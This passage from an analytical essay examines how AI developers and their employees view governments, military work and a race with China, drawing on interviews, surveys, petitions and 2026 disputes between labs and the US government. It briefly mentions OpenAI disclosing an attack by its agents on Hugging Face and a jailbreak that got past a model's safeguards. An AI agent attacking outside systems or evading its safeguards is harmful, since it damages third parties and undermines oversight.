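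| Field and colleagues | No question on rival states; an optional one on a treaty | Mostly companies; some mentions of government intervention, spies and national power |
| Sun, as told to 80,000 Hours | Broad questions about AI's effect on the world | Other American laboratories |

The number of people who mention a subject unprompted is only a minimum for the number who are concerned about it. Six of the 25 researchers brought up the concentration of power. Six mentions would be expected if 20 of them were worried and each had a 30 per cent chance of raising it unprompted, or if about seven were worried and each had a 90 per cent chance. Asking directly produces an overcount, because almost anyone asked about the AI race will say something about it, including people who never think of it otherwise. Interviewers can get around this by asking an open question first, naming China only later,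 and reporting the two sets of answers separately.

Even the counts need careful reading. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that power concentration was among the concerns people raised most often, but by their tally it came up in six interviews, compared with 17 for the fear that institutions would fail to keep pace. They also report that 17 of 25 people expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments, but only ten were sorted into the "internal" category. The larger figure presumably includes people with mixed views. Field developed the themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the answers, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed.

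Access is a bigger problem. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", which selects people who take the idea seriously enough to write about it, even if only to attack it. Ten came through personal contacts or *snowball sampling*, in which each participant suggests others. The interviewers asked for names of people who would disagree, but referrals still tend to stay within one social circle, and theirs started from a training programme for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. This approach could easily miss engineers who build AI for the armed forces, whose views on China would be especially relevant here.

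The Bay Area is also only one of several social worlds in AI. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* draws on interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors in New York. They set themselves apart from the "hype-beasts" of San Francisco while profiting from the same promises about AI. If New Yorkers look down on San Francisco's talk of AGI, they may feel the same about its views on geopolitics, or they may find its story about China useful for raising money.

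Anonymity makes people more willing to speak, but it makes their statements harder to evaluate. Readers have to trust Sun's choice of quotations, since nobody else can go back to the researchers she quotes and ask what they meant. Field and colleagues give each participant a number and a type of employer, but not the employer's name. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the person who predicted an FBI raid worked for a company with government contracts, which would affect how seriously to take the prediction.

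Even when promised anonymity, an employee who knows about an unreleased model, a suspected foreign theft or a private meeting with intelligence officials is usually forbidden to discuss it. The people most willing to talk about AI and national security may therefore be those who know least about it. If companies keep more of their best systems to themselves, as many of the 25 expected, interviews will reveal less about the systems that matter most to governments.

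Finally, people do not always act on what they say. Sun met researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone at around 10 per cent but kept going to work. She takes even joking talk of a "permanent underclass" fairly seriously, because she has seen people act on it. A friend at Berkeley told her that about half of the doctoral students in the friend's group had decided to finish early to join AI laboratories. Nobody has collected similar evidence about geopolitics. An engineer who truly believed a Chinese victory would be catastrophic might accept tedious security checks, turn down a better-paid job at a company with weak protection against spies, or move to defence work. Researchers could count such decisions and compare them with what the same people say about China.

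## What surveys and petitions show about technical staff

Interviews can show that some developers hold an opinion, but only surveys can show how common it is. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups of researchers surveyed technical staff about governments and armed forces. The surveys followed a series of employee protests, the best known of which concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect and classify objects in images. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war". Some walked out or resigned, and Google did not renew its contract. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies signed a statement about the speed of AI development.

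### Surveys from 2019 to 2021

In September and October 2019, 524 researchers, about 17 per cent of those invited, answered a survey. Each had a paper accepted at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. They rated how far they trusted various organisations to develop and manage AI in the best interests of the public. International and scientific bodies received high ratings, most Western technology companies received moderately high ones, and national militaries and Chinese technology companies received low ones.

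For *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University emailed a survey to about 4,000 company employees with AI skills in six American cities and received 160 responses, a rate of 4 per cent. The survey asked whether they generally felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project paid for by the Defense Department. Of the 140 who answered, 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent neutral and under a quarter negative. Aiken and colleagues wrote that most were positive or neutral, though most were also neutral or negative.

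They also ran an experiment in which each person read about one of several imaginary contracts. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing to work on the contract, compared with 42 per cent of those who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in combat. Only 19 people read the combat version, so the 42 per cent was eight people. Even if those 19 were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 23 to 64 per cent.

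Aiken and colleagues came close to testing whether the race narrative persuades engineers when they asked what might make people more willing to do Pentagon work. One of the listed options was a greater threat to the United States from foreign adversaries. Of those who already felt positive about such work, 40 per cent (about 21 of 53) chose this option, compared with 9 per cent (about 3 of 33) of those who felt negative. Warnings about a rival may therefore encourage people who already favour military work without winning over its opponents.

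Most of the 75 respondents did not trust the Chinese government at all to develop AI in the public interest. Only a minority trusted the American government, military or technology companies, although more than three quarters trusted their own employer. Someone with these opinions has reason to fear a Chinese lead but little reason to feel safe with an American one. Nearly everyone thought national governments should be responsible for limiting the harm AI does, including many who did not trust the American or Chinese government to develop it.

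RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* draws on a survey of 1,178 software engineers, conducted between December 2020 and April 2021 (Edwards 2022, *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*). They worked at three large Silicon Valley companies or for defence contractors, or had graduated from leading computer science departments. RAND asked how comfortable they were with scenarios that varied in distance from the battlefield, destructiveness and the amount of human oversight (i-HLS, *AI for Military Uses*). About a third of the Silicon Valley engineers were uncomfortable with lethal uses. Among all respondents, 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*.

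More than 75 per cent of each group considered China and Russia serious threats, and nearly 90 per cent of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. Among the Silicon Valley engineers, 33 per cent were uncomfortable with lethal AI, so at least 8 per cent must have held that view and also seen China as a serious threat. If the two opinions were unrelated, the overlap would be about 25 per cent.

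Very few people answered either survey. RAND's response rate was 1.1 per cent, which means it invited more than 100,000 engineers. About 4 per cent replied to CSET's survey. The share of all those invited who were positive about Pentagon work could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5 per cent, if everyone who did not reply disliked it, to about 97.5 per cent, if they all liked it. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who did not reply. Aiken and colleagues left national defence out of some invitations, and the response rate hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring. RAND may have had more trouble recruiting people who distrust the military, since two Pentagon offices paid for its survey, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement* shows.

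All three surveys predate ChatGPT, and no later survey clearly replaces them. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, but that survey was about AI's effect on society and took place in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models. Two surveys published in 2026 dealt with military AI but questioned other groups. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports on the general public in nine countries. More recent evidence about large numbers of developers comes mostly from the petitions they sign.

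### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees published their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They asked the American government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reasons were that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.

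The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They did not describe the tools, say when governments should use them, or commit their own companies to anything, and they mentioned neither China nor human extinction. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called the wording "softpedaling" and complained that "emerging risks" could refer either to models that break into other companies' computers or to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it because blunter language would have attracted fewer signatures. Van Lente saw the same advantage in vague technological promises.

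A GitHub user copied the list of signatories that evening. That copy, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Some signatories don't build models, including a recruiter and a public-sector salesperson at Anthropic.

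Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. The share among Google's AI developers is probably lower, because Trask's staff total of about 10,000 appears to cover only Google DeepMind, while some signatories work elsewhere in Google, including its cloud business.

The timing also matters. The employees may have held their opinions for years, but they signed just after an alarming event and, at Anthropic, after their employer had taken a similar position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, a week before the statement.

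### Why no company could slow down alone

Many signatories left comments. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued that competition rewards whichever company or country will move fastest and accept the most risk. Jon Wolverton of Google felt that competition also pushes every laboratory to do as little as possible about catastrophic risks. Stephanie Chan, also of Google, pointed out that competition law makes it harder for companies to coordinate. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that one practical reason to involve a government is that somebody neutral has to check that a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules.

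Axios' headline compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all slowed down. Some of the comments instead describe an *assurance game*, in which a company would rather slow down as long as the others do too. The illustrative numbers below show what each outcome is worth to one company.

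| The company's choice | Others slow down | Others race |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |

If the company puts the chance that the others will slow down at *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 3*p* + 1, so it is always better. In the assurance game, racing is worth *p* + 1, so slowing down is better if *p* is above one half.

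A petition can raise *p*, the probability a company assigns to its rivals' cooperating. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, and Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that people in China and the United States would see that everyone else wanted to slow down too. This could be enough if the companies are in an assurance game, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company gains by racing even when it is certain of its rivals' good intentions. Governments would then have to change the payoffs through inspections and penalties, and they would need the tools the statement requests to do so.

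Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordination among American laboratories was feasible and might be straightforward, but he saw an arms race with China as a much larger threat. If he is right, an agreement that works for American companies could still fail between the American and Chinese governments.

### Who competes, what governments do and what a lead is worth

The statement names both companies and countries as competitors. This is broader than the usual race narrative and the reasoning Sun heard from researchers, who worried about other American laboratories. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort, but did not ask it to take over the laboratories or help them win.

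The signatories did not say what the leader in AI gains, and their comments suggest they would have struggled to agree. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that the United States should keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advance. His colleague Micah Carroll feared that no nation would win an international race and that "we will all lose together". Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China, which he said had shown an interest in cooperating on safety. All three could sign because preparing for a slowdown is compatible with wanting to stay ahead. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the signatories disagree.

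The absence of China from the text is weak evidence about whether the signatories believe in a race with it. Amodei signed even though, as Willison mentions, he had recently repeated his warning about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones. Signing also did not imply support for the slowdown he called for in September. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, for example, signed in July while saying that he did not yet consider the pace dangerous.

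Some were also wary of the government whose help they were requesting. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he distrusted any government's use of such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands, and thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be bad. In 2020, CSET's respondents had likewise given governments the main responsibility for preventing harm but had not trusted the American government to develop AI.

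### What a signature can and cannot show

Signing a petition usually takes more commitment than answering a survey, because colleagues and future employers can see who signed. How much commitment it takes also depends on the signatory's employer. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, and some may have felt awkward about leaving their names off. A signature from someone whose company had not endorsed the statement is probably better evidence of personal conviction. Even with senior support for the statement, 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously.

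Nobody counted the people who read the statement and declined to sign. The roughly 97 per cent of OpenAI employees who had not signed by that evening include people who opposed it, people who wanted stronger wording, and people who had been too busy to look. Researchers could use a survey to distinguish these groups and to ask the same people about China, military work and the value of a lead in AI.

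Petitions also miss quiet dissent. Aiken and colleagues asked people what they would do if their employer bid for the contract they had read about. For the battlefield contracts, the most common answer was to avoid working on the project. Very few said they would resign or protest publicly. A company could therefore have many employees who refuse to build weapons but hardly any who protest in public.

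On the other hand, senior people at rival companies put their names to the same sentence, which a survey would not have achieved. Their signatures are good evidence that such an alliance is possible, though they don't reliably indicate how many employees agree.

### Protests over military work

Employees who protest military contracts usually demand something their employer can do alone. Google, for example, could leave Project Maven without anyone else's permission. Employees do not always succeed. Microsoft workers called on their company to withdraw its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract, but Microsoft kept bidding and won the contract in October 2019.

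In early 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", after the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had refused. Their staff therefore faced a coordination problem like the one in July, because one company's refusal achieves little if a competitor accepts. Employee groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published a separate letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal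 fight*).

| Staff action | Request | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | Leave a Pentagon project | Google |
| JEDI protest, 2018 | Drop a Pentagon bid | Microsoft |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's demands | Google and OpenAI, preferably together |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Develop tools for slowing AI | The American government, with other countries |

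The two letters of 2026 drew on different groups. *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, gives an early count of 691 signatures from Google and 96 from OpenAI for the military letter. "Pacing the Frontier" had 191 from Google and 330 from OpenAI on its first evening. The military letter thus had more than three times as many Google signatures as the other, and for OpenAI the ratio was reversed. The letters had been open for different lengths of time, and OpenAI had endorsed only the second, so the difference may reflect how the organisers recruited people or what felt safe to sign. But it is a reason not to treat "AI staff" as one movement whose members object to everything their companies do with governments.

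In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that researchers and engineers in company and university AI laboratories are themselves geopolitical actors. Reis leaves out the data labellers and content moderators on whom AI systems also depend. In Reis's account, regulation is likely to be weak because governments that want the power AI companies provide are reluctant to restrain them. The people who design the systems can influence them from inside, and their employers have to listen because these workers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. Reis cites Project Maven and an anonymous letter in which Google and Amazon workers urged their companies to cancel a contract with Israel.

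This position paper presents no new data on how often such pressure works. Reis borrows a test of power from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, under which someone has power if they influence others more than others influence them. By that standard, the Maven protesters had power over Google, but it is much less clear that they had any over the Pentagon, which could look for another supplier. Reis also acknowledges that workers seem to have resisted military contracts less in recent years. The 2026 letters show that workers can still organise, but not that they can change what a government does.

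Reis proposes that workers help design tools for examining how their work serves the interests of different states. CSET's survey gives a practical reason to start more simply, by telling employees which governments would be paying for their work so that they can object before a contract is signed. Only 17 per cent of respondents always knew who was funding their projects, and fewer than half thought their opinions counted in their company's funding decisions.

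## What role developers give to national governments

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the American government to help slow AI down, while the Google staff who protested against Project Maven wanted their company to stop working for it. Executives, investors and writers disagree just as widely about what governments should do. Some want the state to run AGI development or buy AI for its armed forces. Others want it to regulate the companies, build and sell AI infrastructure, or stay out of the way. Writers can easily ask for several of these at once in an essay, but doing so is harder once a government gives an order, as the American government did several times in 2026.

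### Running the project or buying the product

Aschenbrenner made the clearest case for a national AGI project in "Situational Awareness". He expected the American government to have one by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and none should decide alone how to use it. He imagined the leading companies working for the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than officials taking over the laboratories outright.

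Within months, a similar idea had spread beyond technology circles to Congress. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at Palantir before he joined the Trump administration, believed that China was racing to AGI. Fang, in *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, doubts that it was, as do Rendall and colleagues.

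Kokotajlo's worry about concentrated power applies to any project of this kind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned in 2025 that China would notice an AGI project on that scale and might sabotage it or start its own.

Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, wants the government as a partner and customer. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with the company's lawyer Nicholas Zamiska, he complains that Silicon Valley has "lost its way" by treating the government as an obstacle, and that engineers who could have strengthened the armed forces built delivery apps instead. In April 2026 Palantir published a 22-point manifesto by Karp, quoted in the online magazine Public Seminar. In it he argues that democracies need "hard power" to survive, and that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology.

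He is asking for a return to an older arrangement. As Fang recounts, Stanford University's income from government contracts and grants rose from less than $2 million in 1951 to $8.3 million in 1960, and a missile manufacturer was the largest employer in Santa Clara County before the personal computer industry took over. The new partnership still depends largely on investors' expectation that the government will buy much more. By 2025 the 100 leading defence companies backed by venture capital had raised more than $70 billion privately, compared with $29 billion in federal awards, and they received less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

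An obvious objection to Karp's argument is that Palantir sells what he says the country needs. Fang's stronger objection is that Karp and others justify American military superiority by pointing to what autocrats would do with AI, while Palantir also builds surveillance tools for the Trump administration's mass deportations. Even if adversaries press ahead with AI, that doesn't settle which uses a democracy should allow, or whether the supplier has any say in them.

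### Inspecting, building and selling

Amodei is the most prominent advocate of the government as regulator and verifier, and his plan for pacing AI relies on outside checks. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Andreessen usually objects that established companies like regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Finding a competent inspector is a more practical difficulty. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. But an intelligence agency works in secret, so the public cannot easily check its judgements, and China would be very unlikely to accept the NSA as the verifier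 of an international agreement.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has told governments since 2024 that every country needs to build *sovereign AI*, meaning AI that runs on infrastructure the country controls and reflects its own language and culture. OpenAI offers to help foreign governments build data centres through its OpenAI for Countries programme. In the diffusion race, each such sale counts as a gain for the United States.

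Companies also want government help to build data centres at home. Nick Srnicek argues in *Silicon Empires* (2026), reviewed in Public Seminar, that data centres need so much land, water, energy and minerals that their owners depend on a state willing to secure supply chains, remove regulations and override local opposition. President Trump has been willing to help. He announced the Stargate data centre project on his second day in office, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* reports that he backed more data centres at the same time as a safety agreement in September 2026.

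A country that builds sovereign AI with American chips and models still depends on the United States. A customer can own the data center and still lose access to the model running there, as foreign users of Anthropic's models learned in June 2026.

### Leaving the state behind

Some technologists would rather avoid governments. In the 1990s, as Fang recounts, hackers fought American export controls on encryption, and the activist John Perry Barlow declared that governments had no right to govern cyberspace. Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, went further in *The Network State* (2022). He proposed that online communities raise money, buy land in many places and eventually win diplomatic recognition as new countries. People could choose a government the way they choose a service, and a government that regulated too much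 would lose its residents.

This plan suits software and finance better than advanced AI. A community scattered across the world could write code, but it would struggle to obtain export-controlled chips or a power station, or to defend either against an army. Its property rights would also depend on existing states. Próspera, a largely self-governing, Silicon Valley-backed business zone on a Honduran island, is the best-known attempt at a private jurisdiction. When Honduras repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, the company that runs Próspera claimed nearly $11 billion in compensation under a trade treaty.

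### The end of the bans on military use

Companies' conduct helps show whether they mean what they say about the role of governments, particularly when they have to give something up. Between January 2024 and February 2025, four leading American developers relaxed their limits on military work, but they gave up little by doing so.

| Company | Earlier limit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned "military and warfare" uses | Dropped that ban in January 2024 but still barred customers from developing weapons; won a $200 million Pentagon contract in June 2025 |
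| Anthropic | Applied its general usage rules to governments | Made exceptions for selected agencies from June 2024; announced models for defence and intelligence agencies in June 2025 |
| Meta | Banned military use of Llama, its open model | Exempted American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024 |
| Google | Pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms | Removed the pledge in February 2025 |

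Google justified its decision partly by citing a global competition for AI leadership, adding, "We believe democracies should lead in AI development." OpenAI had changed its rules earlier, and presented the change mainly as a way to make them clearer.

All four companies had come to accept the government as a military customer, but their reasons are hard to separate. They may have believed that democracies needed their help. They could also see a large business opportunity, and each company that relaxed its limits made it harder for the others to keep theirs. Google's three competitors had all relaxed their limits before Google did. It is not possible to tell from published policies which consideration came first, though internal documents might show it.

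### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions. The Pentagon could not use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on a court's account.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Hegseth relied on a 2018 law that grew largely out of worries about foreign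 suppliers.

Anthropic challenged this designation and a parallel one under a different law. In August, a federal court in California found the parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Because the courts ruled on separate designations, neither decision automatically cancelled the other.

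Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling contradicted the Californian one and gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition still appeared undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

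Both sides accepted that the Pentagon should use advanced AI but disagreed about who decides what the Pentagon may do with it. Eastman (2026) takes the government's side in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, arguing that the armed forces need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is a serious argument, because an AI developer, unlike a rifle maker, can change its product after selling it. But it mainly supports buying from another supplier. The designation also affects Anthropic's business with other companies, since lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise defence contractors to consider whether to stop using its products entirely.

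In January, before the ultimatum, Amodei wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Both uses Anthropic refused fit that exception. Anthropic may also have been thinking of its staff, many of whom would have objected, or of customers who like its reputation for caution. But those concerns would also have to explain why Anthropic was willing to lose the Pentagon's business.

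### Control over new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) said the order rules out any mandatory federal licence or clearance for releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

The US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, says the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The White House was worried that China might gain access to Mythos 5.

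Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the technical case for the directive. The company said it had seen the jailbreak find only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other companies' public models could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic still complied, and repeated that it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a proper legal process.

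Amodei had long argued for export controls to keep advanced chips from China, and now the government was applying them to his own company, also because of China. Someone can consistently support restrictions on chips and think a particular restriction on a model is unjustified. But executives who tell officials that AI decides the balance of power should expect those officials to want control over it.

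The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

OpenAI had a similar experience with less public conflict. In late June the administration asked it to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of customers. Roytburg and Nolan report that the government had to approve these customers first (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026), whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part. The company added that this process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from the people who need them. Altman told employees much the same in a memo.

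After more testing and meetings, OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given it a "green light", but the White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." Officially, then, OpenAI had waited by choice, but it had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor to withdraw two models, which may have made a request hard to refuse.

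VandeHei reports that this kind of control goes further than the public knows. He says the NSA examines unreleased models and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't name the models, but he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the companies already have a regulator, but one without the published rules and legal process that Anthropic asked for. The White House denies that companies need its permission.

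The public arrangement is much lighter. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised outside evaluation and independent oversight by their boards, and Trump called the pact "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled.

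### The request about cryptography

By the summer of 2026, AI companies had begun finding weaknesses in the mathematics that protects online communication. On 28 July, Anthropic published two of its results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Its model had found new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher, but neither threatened any system in use.

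The companies kept other findings private. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a Commerce Department testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not say whether all of them had paused. The *New York Times* also reported a request for a pause and attributed it to the NSA.

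On 2 December the NSA called for organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately, and eight technology companies backed the call. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported them to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods.

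The companies did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and added that American laboratories are not the only ones. Three days later the NSA told Axios that, "contrary to reports", it was not slowing down advances in technology. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency's statement at length. In it, the agency did not directly say whether anyone had asked for a pause in cryptography. The administration could have made a narrow request and still believed that it was not slowing technology in general.

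Fear of China led to opposite conclusions about whether a company should try to make a discovery first. Doing so may help China if China is likely to steal the discovery, but if China would soon make it anyway, the United States gains by finding the weakness it reveals early and repairing it. The right policy depends on how secure the laboratories are and how far behind Chinese researchers are, neither of which can be settled by repeating that there is a race.

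The episode also shows how far the largest companies have moved from the hackers of the 1990s, who thought encryption was none of the government's business. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government over what to publish. The government began to treat voluntary promises as obligations, a step that Van Lente's cycle also includes. On 5 December the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said it was critical that companies act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports his remark alongside the companies' statement.

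### Belief, law and money

What these decisions say about a company's beliefs depends on whether it was free to refuse and what refusing would have cost.

| Decision | Could the company refuse? | Likely cost of refusing | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxing limits on military use, 2024–25 | Yes | Contracts lost to competitors | All four companies relaxed them |
| "Any lawful use" terms, February 2026 | Yes | Pentagon business and possible retaliation | Anthropic refused |
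| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Only by breaking the law or winning in court | Legal penalties | Anthropic complied and objected |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Officially, yes | Possibly an order like Anthropic's | OpenAI agreed and objected |
| Reported request to pause cryptography research, 2026 | Unclear | Unknown | Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access and announced no pause |

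Anthropic's refusal in February is the strongest evidence of what a developer believes, because the company could have accepted the terms and knew that refusing would be expensive. Its compliance in June is weak evidence, since the law required it. Both companies' objections to the release restrictions are also weak evidence, because any business dislikes having its product delayed and they had little to lose by objecting.

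Srnicek explains what companies ask of the state by their commercial interests. Start-ups such as OpenAI depend on a nationalist vision of technology to become profitable, so they favour confrontation with China and restrictions on foreign access, while Nvidia and Amazon sell infrastructure around the world and want open markets. As Public Seminar presents it, this explanation accounts well for companies' different demands, including their disagreement over chip exports. It accounts less well for why, in February 2026, OpenAI was reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had refused, since the two companies have very similar businesses. Something besides the type of business must explain that difference, such as Amodei's convictions, his staff, or a decision to appeal to different customers.

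Anthropic has also compromised its principles out of commercial need. According to Fang, Amodei reportedly sought investment in July 2025 from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, neither of which is a democracy, although he may sincerely believe that democracies should lead in AI. He told employees that he was "not thrilled" about it, and that it was hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success".

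Anthropic says it supports a legal power to block unsafe models, but that support has not been tested in a comparable way because Congress has not created such a power. If a regulator with published rules had blocked Anthropic's best model a month before the company's planned share sale, and Anthropic had accepted the decision, that would have been much better evidence of its support than anything it has written about regulation.

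## How the race with China has been used in lobbying

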